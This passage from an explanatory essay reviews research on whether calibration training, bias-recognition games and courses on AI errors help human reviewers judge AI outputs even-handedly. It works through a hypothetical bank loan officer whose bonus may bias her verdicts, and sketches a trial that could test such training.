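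This evidence comes directly from people working with AI, and it gives organisations a reason to care about calibration whether or not their reviewers have anything to gain, but we can learn little from it about reviewers who do. Following the more confident party is a good rule only if a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy whichever answer the reviewer prefers. In the split example, the rule would favour the officer, who is 80% confident, over an AI that is right 75% of the time whenever they disagreed, whether the case was welcome or unwelcome. She would be right to trust herself on the cases where her true accuracy is 92%, but on those where it is 68% she should usually have listened to the AI.

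### Calibration training and motivated reasoning

None of these experiments shows that calibration training reduces motivated reasoning. The white blood cell study came closest to testing a cheap, practical form of training, but what its participants learned would not stop someone from being more overconfident about welcome outputs than unwelcome ones. Suppose the loan officer sees equal numbers of each and says she is 90% confident in every verdict, but is right on 68% of welcome outputs and 92% of unwelcome ones. She is 22 points overconfident about welcome outputs and 2 points underconfident about unwelcome ones, a difference of 24 points. Training then teaches her to say 80% instead. Her confidence now matches her overall accuracy, but she is 12 points overconfident about welcome outputs and 12 points underconfident about unwelcome ones, so the difference is still 24 points.

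That would still do some good. If Rollwage and colleagues are right that confident people pay less attention to contrary evidence, an officer who says 80% instead of 90% might look harder at an AI's warning, including one she dislikes. She might also become less willing to defend her view of the bakery. But an officer who gets a perfect calibration score could take it as proof that her bonus does not affect her judgment.

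To remove the difference, the bank would have to show her separate calibration records for welcome and unwelcome outputs and train her to close the gap between them. It could then test whether the training had worked by assigning bonuses at random. If a trainer needs at least 100 judgments to estimate one person's calibration, the two records would require at least 200, all on loans whose outcomes the bank already knows.

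## Training reviewers to recognise bias

Calibration training may leave the loan officer just as lenient towards welcome outputs as before. The bank could instead teach her what the common biases are, how they affect decisions and what she can do about them. Psychologists have tested courses like this on thousands of people, mostly students, using puzzles and invented problems. Their results are indirect evidence about oversight, and concern how people handle their beliefs more than their wishes. A few newer studies involve people who review AI advice, but most of the teaching was about AI and its mistakes.

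### What a course contains

In 1982 Baruch Fischhoff listed four things a trainer can do: warn people that a bias exists, explain which way it pushes their judgment, give them feedback on their own answers, and coach them at length. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared a video that mostly explained biases with a computer game that did all four. A US intelligence research agency funded the work and chose biases it thought affected every type of intelligence analysis.

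The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error, which is the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. In the 30-minute video, a narrator defined each bias, actors demonstrated it, and the narrator suggested remedies such as considering other explanations. The game took about an hour. Players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions on limited evidence. After each of the three levels, experts explained the biases, and players estimated how biased they had been, then saw how biased their decisions were. They then did practice problems with immediate feedback.

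*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes one type of problem from the game. Someone bakes a cake with honey, margarine and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, and it turns out well. Players learn to test whether the honey was the reason by leaving it out and keeping everything else the same. If the cake is just as good, the honey made no difference. In the same way, a loan officer who thinks the AI misjudges small food businesses should look up the ones it judged correctly.

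### Games and videos

In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh completed the training, randomly assigned to either the game (160) or the video (83). They answered test questions before and immediately after the training, and 196 of them answered again online eight weeks later. The table gives the improvements in standard deviations.

| Measure | Video, straight after | Video, 8 weeks later | Game, straight after | Game, 8 weeks later |
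|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confirmation bias | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Smaller bias blind spot | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Less bias overall (three biases) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| Better at recognising biases | 1.69 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 0.52 |

The video taught people to recognise the biases and tell them apart better than the game did. Scores on a test of this skill rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 among people who watched the video, and from 36 to 59 among those who played the game. But the game did much more to reduce bias in people's own answers. A quiz on definitions at the end of a course would therefore make the video look like the better training.

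The reduction in blind spot may only be a change in how people answer questionnaires, if Mandel and colleagues are right about what such questionnaires measure. The confirmation bias tests are better evidence because people had to solve problems, but the game's effect on them fell by almost half in eight weeks.

The tests included six types of confirmation bias problem, but the game taught only three. Immediately after the game, players had improved about equally on the types they had practised (0.78) and the others (0.79). Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 on the practised types and 0.65 on the others. This suggests that the lesson carried over to new problems, but it is odd that players would retain more of it on types they had never practised.

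Morewedge and colleagues did not test an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests more than once. People who came back for the later test may also have been keener than those who didn't. These problems do not affect the comparison of the game and the video immediately after training. Several of the researchers had helped make the game, but independent analysts checked the data and confirmed the results.

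In a second experiment, on anchoring and two other biases, the video reduced bias about as much as the game, so personal feedback did not always add much. Overall bias fell by 1.75 standard deviations after the video and 1.74 after the game. Twelve weeks later, both reductions were still greater than one standard deviation.

### A decision with no reminder

A common criticism of bias training is that people use it only when they know someone is testing them. A loan officer might do well on a course and then never think of it while reading files. Sellier and colleagues tested this at HEC Paris, a business school that offered its students the game about the missing neighbour. All but two of the 318 students on three graduate programmes volunteered.

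In the following weeks, the students also worked through a case in one of their ordinary classes. Each played the head of a motor-racing team deciding whether to enter a race on a cold day. The engine had failed in some earlier races, and another failure would be expensive, but withdrawing meant a certain loss. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed, but on its own it showed no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. Students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launching in cold weather in 1986.

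Nobody told the students that the case had anything to do with the game, and different staff ran the two. Students had signed up for sessions on different days, so some did the case before playing the game and some after. Of the 108 who had not yet played, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had.

That is a reduction of 19%, the figure in the journal's current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The figure in an earlier version was 29%, which does not match the percentages. The gap between the groups is 13.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 24 points, so the training might have changed the decisions of as few as one student in 50 or as many as one in four.

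The students chose their own sessions, so those who played early may have been better decision-makers to begin with. They scored slightly higher on a test of whether people think past an intuitive wrong answer, though the game itself might have caused that. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores and for students' grades. It also appeared among the 94 students who played within three days of doing the case, at 48% against 72.7%. These students had little reason to differ except in whether they played the game or did the case first. This is fairly good evidence that the game had an effect, although the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

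The students' written reasons give some idea of how the training worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. However, Sellier and colleagues acknowledge that students may have written these arguments to justify a decision they had already made.

Trained students may also have become more cautious in general. Withdrawing from the race was the right choice in this case, so caution would have looked like better reasoning. The researchers found that trained students' lower confidence in their decisions did not explain the effect, but this does not rule out caution, because a cautious person can be confident about withdrawing. A better test would add a second case in which racing was the right choice and measure whether trained students chose to race.

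The study provides weaker evidence about how long the effect lasts. Among students who had played the game within the previous 11 days, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played it 43 to 52 days earlier. This difference is not significant, but the second group had only 57 students, and its figure doesn't differ significantly from the untrained students' 72.2% either. In 2024 the researchers described the work in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* as a single field experiment that others needed to replicate in different areas.

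The case gave students a mild reason to prefer racing, since the story and the payoffs both made it attractive. But no student would lose money if the engine failed or earn a bonus for racing. The loan officer has a stronger reason to stop looking after she sees the first graph.

### Watching other people, and people who see no need

Courses with individual feedback take time, but trainees may be able to learn from feedback given to someone else. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (2020), using the second game, which covers anchoring and two other biases. Of 277 people in Boston, 66 played the game while another 64 each watched one player's screen live, seeing the player's decisions and the feedback on them. Others watched the video or took a five-minute break between two sets of test questions.

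Watching a player reduced bias more than answering the questions twice did. This helps to answer the worry about practice in the earlier experiments, although the test did not include confirmation bias. People in the Airbnb experiment spotted bias more easily in an algorithm than in themselves, and they might also learn more easily from a colleague's mistakes than from their own. An officer could watch a recording of a colleague reviewing the AI's predictions and then see where the colleague had been too lenient.

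In two further experiments, Yoon and colleagues taught people to average their own estimate with an adviser's. Watching someone else use the rule made people take more advice, and adding an explanation of the rule increased this effect. But the combination improved accuracy further only when the researchers had chosen the advice so that averaging would help. Similarly, teaching reviewers to give weight to an AI's advice helps only if theAI's advice is good.

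Reviewers who see themselves as much less biased than other people may benefit least from training. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire that measures this blind spot by asking people how prone they and the average American are to each of 14 biases. People with larger blind spots gave less weight to other people's advice and benefited less from training against a different bias. The researchers compare this to addiction, where people must recognise their problem before they will act on it. The blind spot was largely unrelated to intelligence and general decision-making ability, so an organisation couldn't avoid the problem by training only its most intelligent reviewers.

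One response would be to begin the course with the blind spot. In the Paris study, trained students rated other people 0.88 points more biased than themselves on this questionnaire, compared with 1.27 points for untrained students. It is unknown whether the smaller gap made them more ready to learn from the rest of the game, because the game taught everything together.

Other courses have usually had smaller effects than the games. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 trials that measured how often people showed a bias, training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). At that effect size, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students. All the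 trials either had weaknesses that could have distorted their results or left out details needed to rule such weaknesses out. There were also signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller.

This figure is a better guide than those for the games to what a bank should expect from an ordinary course, but the two are not directly comparable. The trials behind it compared trained people with untrained people, whereas Morewedge and colleagues compared the same people before and after training, and seem to have measured the change relative to how much it varied from person to person.

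Longer courses may reduce bias more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, 2026) reports on a semester-long university class that taught students rules of good reasoning and gave them practice in recognising when each rule applied. These students showed less bias than students in other philosophy classes on every rule except the one covering the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. The differences on the other rules were more than 0.8 standard deviations and lasted up to 16 months.

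All these courses teach people to test ideas more fairly, but none removes the wish for a particular answer. The officer might use her training selectively, looking hard for evidence against each prediction of default but forgetting to do so for predictions of repayment. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because they did not compare how trained people treated welcome and unwelcome conclusions.

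### Training people to monitor their own thinking

A different approach is to train metacognitive sensitivity directly. Carpenter and colleagues tried this in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (2019). Over eight sessions, participants made simple visual judgments and rated their confidence in each. One group received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the other only on their accuracy. The first group became better at judging their own performance, and the improvement carried over to a memory test they had not practised.

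Rouy and colleagues questioned this result in *Metacognitive Improvement* (2022). They pointed out that participants had earned no reward in the first session, so they may have taken less care over their confidence ratings before the training than during it. The instructions for the confidence scale also did not match the way the researchers later rewarded people for using it, so participants could have improved just by working out the reward scheme. When Rouy and colleagues repeated the training without these two problems, they found moderate evidence that it had no effect on metacognition.

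It is doubtful whether this kind of training works even for simple visual judgments, where nobody has a reason to prefer one answer. Even if it did work, an officer who knew which of her verdicts were doubtful still would not know whether her bonus had influenced them.

### Teaching reviewers about the AI's mistakes

Training for people who work with AI usually deals with the machine's faults. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, which covered what chatbots can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's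 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Half of the doctors had access to ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations. The other half had access to recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six patients. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each of those cases.

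Twenty hours of teaching did not make doctors immune to bad AI advice. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. In the three altered cases, one group received good advice and the other received bad advice, so the gap between them overstates how far the bad advice misled doctors. Part of the gap comes from missing out on good advice. The researchers would have needed a third group with no AI to separate the two effects.

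Other trials add warnings at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes one with 72 physicians trained in AI. Its sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, registered the trial to test two reminders together: how accurate the chatbot usually is, and a colour code showing how far to trust its answer in each case. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for medical students who have not yet started working with patients. It combines a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with practice on a chatbot. Both approaches teach people about the AI rather than about their own preferences.

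Warnings like these could make a reviewer more sceptical without making her more accurate or more even-handed. Suppose the officer from the 200-output audit takes a course on AI errors that lowers her criterion by 0.3 for every output and leaves her skill unchanged. The calculation gives these results:

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed in welcome outputs | 20 of 50 | About 14 of 50 |
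| Errors missed in unwelcome outputs | 8 of 50 | About 5 of 50 |
| Right outputs wrongly flagged | 19 of 100 | About 28 of 100 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 153 of 200 | About 153 of 200 |
| Gap between her two criteria | 0.72 | 0.72 |

After the course, the reviewer misses about 19 errors instead of 28, but she also raises about nine more false alarms, and her double standard is exactly as large as before. A bank that counted only missed errors would mistake this for success. To tell whether a course has improved reviewers' judgment, researchers have to test them on correct outputs as well as wrong ones, and check whether they accept the correct ones.

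### Military cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) seemed to find that future army officers relied less on bad advice than members of the public did, without rejecting more good advice. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was wrong in some rounds, and could change their answer.

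Kahn and colleagues found that in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9%. The two groups failed to switch to the AI's right answer about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. Kahn and colleagues call this failure algorithm aversion, meaning distrust of good advice from a machine.

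However, that figure probably includes many people who had no need to switch. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and the AI was the adviser in about four of every nine rounds, or about 524 in total. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included nearly all the rounds with AI advice, whether or not it differed from the participant's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then received matching advice from the AI would count as having rejected good advice. The similar rates therefore don't show that cadets and the public were equally willing to accept a correction.

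The finding about wrong advice is more solid, but it is not clear that training caused it. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, little better than guessing, so the public had good reason to follow advice. The finding held when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the cadets differed from the public in ways that are harder to measure. They had chosen a military career, and they took part in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before many people had used a chatbot.

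West Point teaches cadets about AI and decision-making under pressure, but it did not assign students to this education at random, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that it explains the result. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. This suggests a general habit more than a particular suspicion of machines. The survey measured their behaviour only once, at an unspecified time after any particular lesson, and no participant had a reason to hope that an aircraft was friendly.

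### Drawing attention to the reviewer's own biases

One study of AI review did direct participants' attention to themselves. In 2025 Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 Americans to choose job applicants to interview with help from a simulated AI. For each job, participants picked three of five candidates. Two were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

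Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or when the AI recommended one candidate of each race. When the AI favoured either group, participants favoured that group too. They followed the AI's choices about 90% of the time even when it recommended candidates of only one race.

Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test. In this test, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can, and researchers treat differences in speed as a sign of associations people may not be aware of, such as one between a race and competence. Most of the bias remained, and it's unclear how many decisions changed because the university's account does not give the starting level.

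The test may have worked by revealing that the study was about race, which the researchers had tried to hide. Participants may then have wanted to look fair, as the Dutch civil servants perhaps did after the benefits scandal. They probably did not correct a bias of their own, because they had shown little bias when they worked without the AI. It is more likely that the test made them notice race in the AI's recommendations. That would still be useful in an overseer, but it is different from noticing that one wants a particular answer.

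The four candidates were equally qualified, so there was no right answer, and the study could measure only whether people's choices became more even, not whether they became more accurate. The researchers gave the test just before the task, so the study does not show whether a recruiter who took it during training would still be affected a month later.

None of these studies taught people to spot their own motivated reasoning and then tested them on AI outputs. The hiring study comes closest, because it combined a prompt about people's own minds with decisions about AI advice. But participants had nothing to gain from choosing one candidate over another, and the test didn't teach them how to check a decision.

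### What a direct test would need

A bank could run the missing experiment on its own officers. A randomly chosen half would take a course modelled on the game, in which they would review the AI's predictions, estimate how much their bonus had affected their judgement, see how differently they had treated welcome and unwelcome outputs, and practise on new files. The other half would take an ordinary course on the AI's mistakes. The bank would then run its hidden audit on both groups, with bonuses attached to loans at random. If the first course worked, the gap between an officer's criteria for welcome and unwelcome outputs would shrink, and her skill at telling right outputs from wrong would stay the same or improve.

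The number of officers a trial needs depends on how well the course works. The trial would need about 230 officers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, the average in classroom trials. It would need only about 25 in each group to detect an effect of 0.8, like those Bishop reports. The trial with the Pakistani doctors had 22 in each group, which was enough to find a large effect of bad advice but far too few to detect the usual effect of an ordinary course.

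The bank would also have to repeat the hidden test for months, because officers' behaviour will change as they get used to the AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. People may check an algorithm less as it keeps proving right, ignore it after too many false alarms, or gradually learn when to trust it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving people access to the algorithm, and removing it, at different times, so that researchers can compare experienced users with new ones on the same date. If the bank staggered its course in the same way, it could compare officers trained last week with officers trained six months ago and see whether the earlier training still made a difference.
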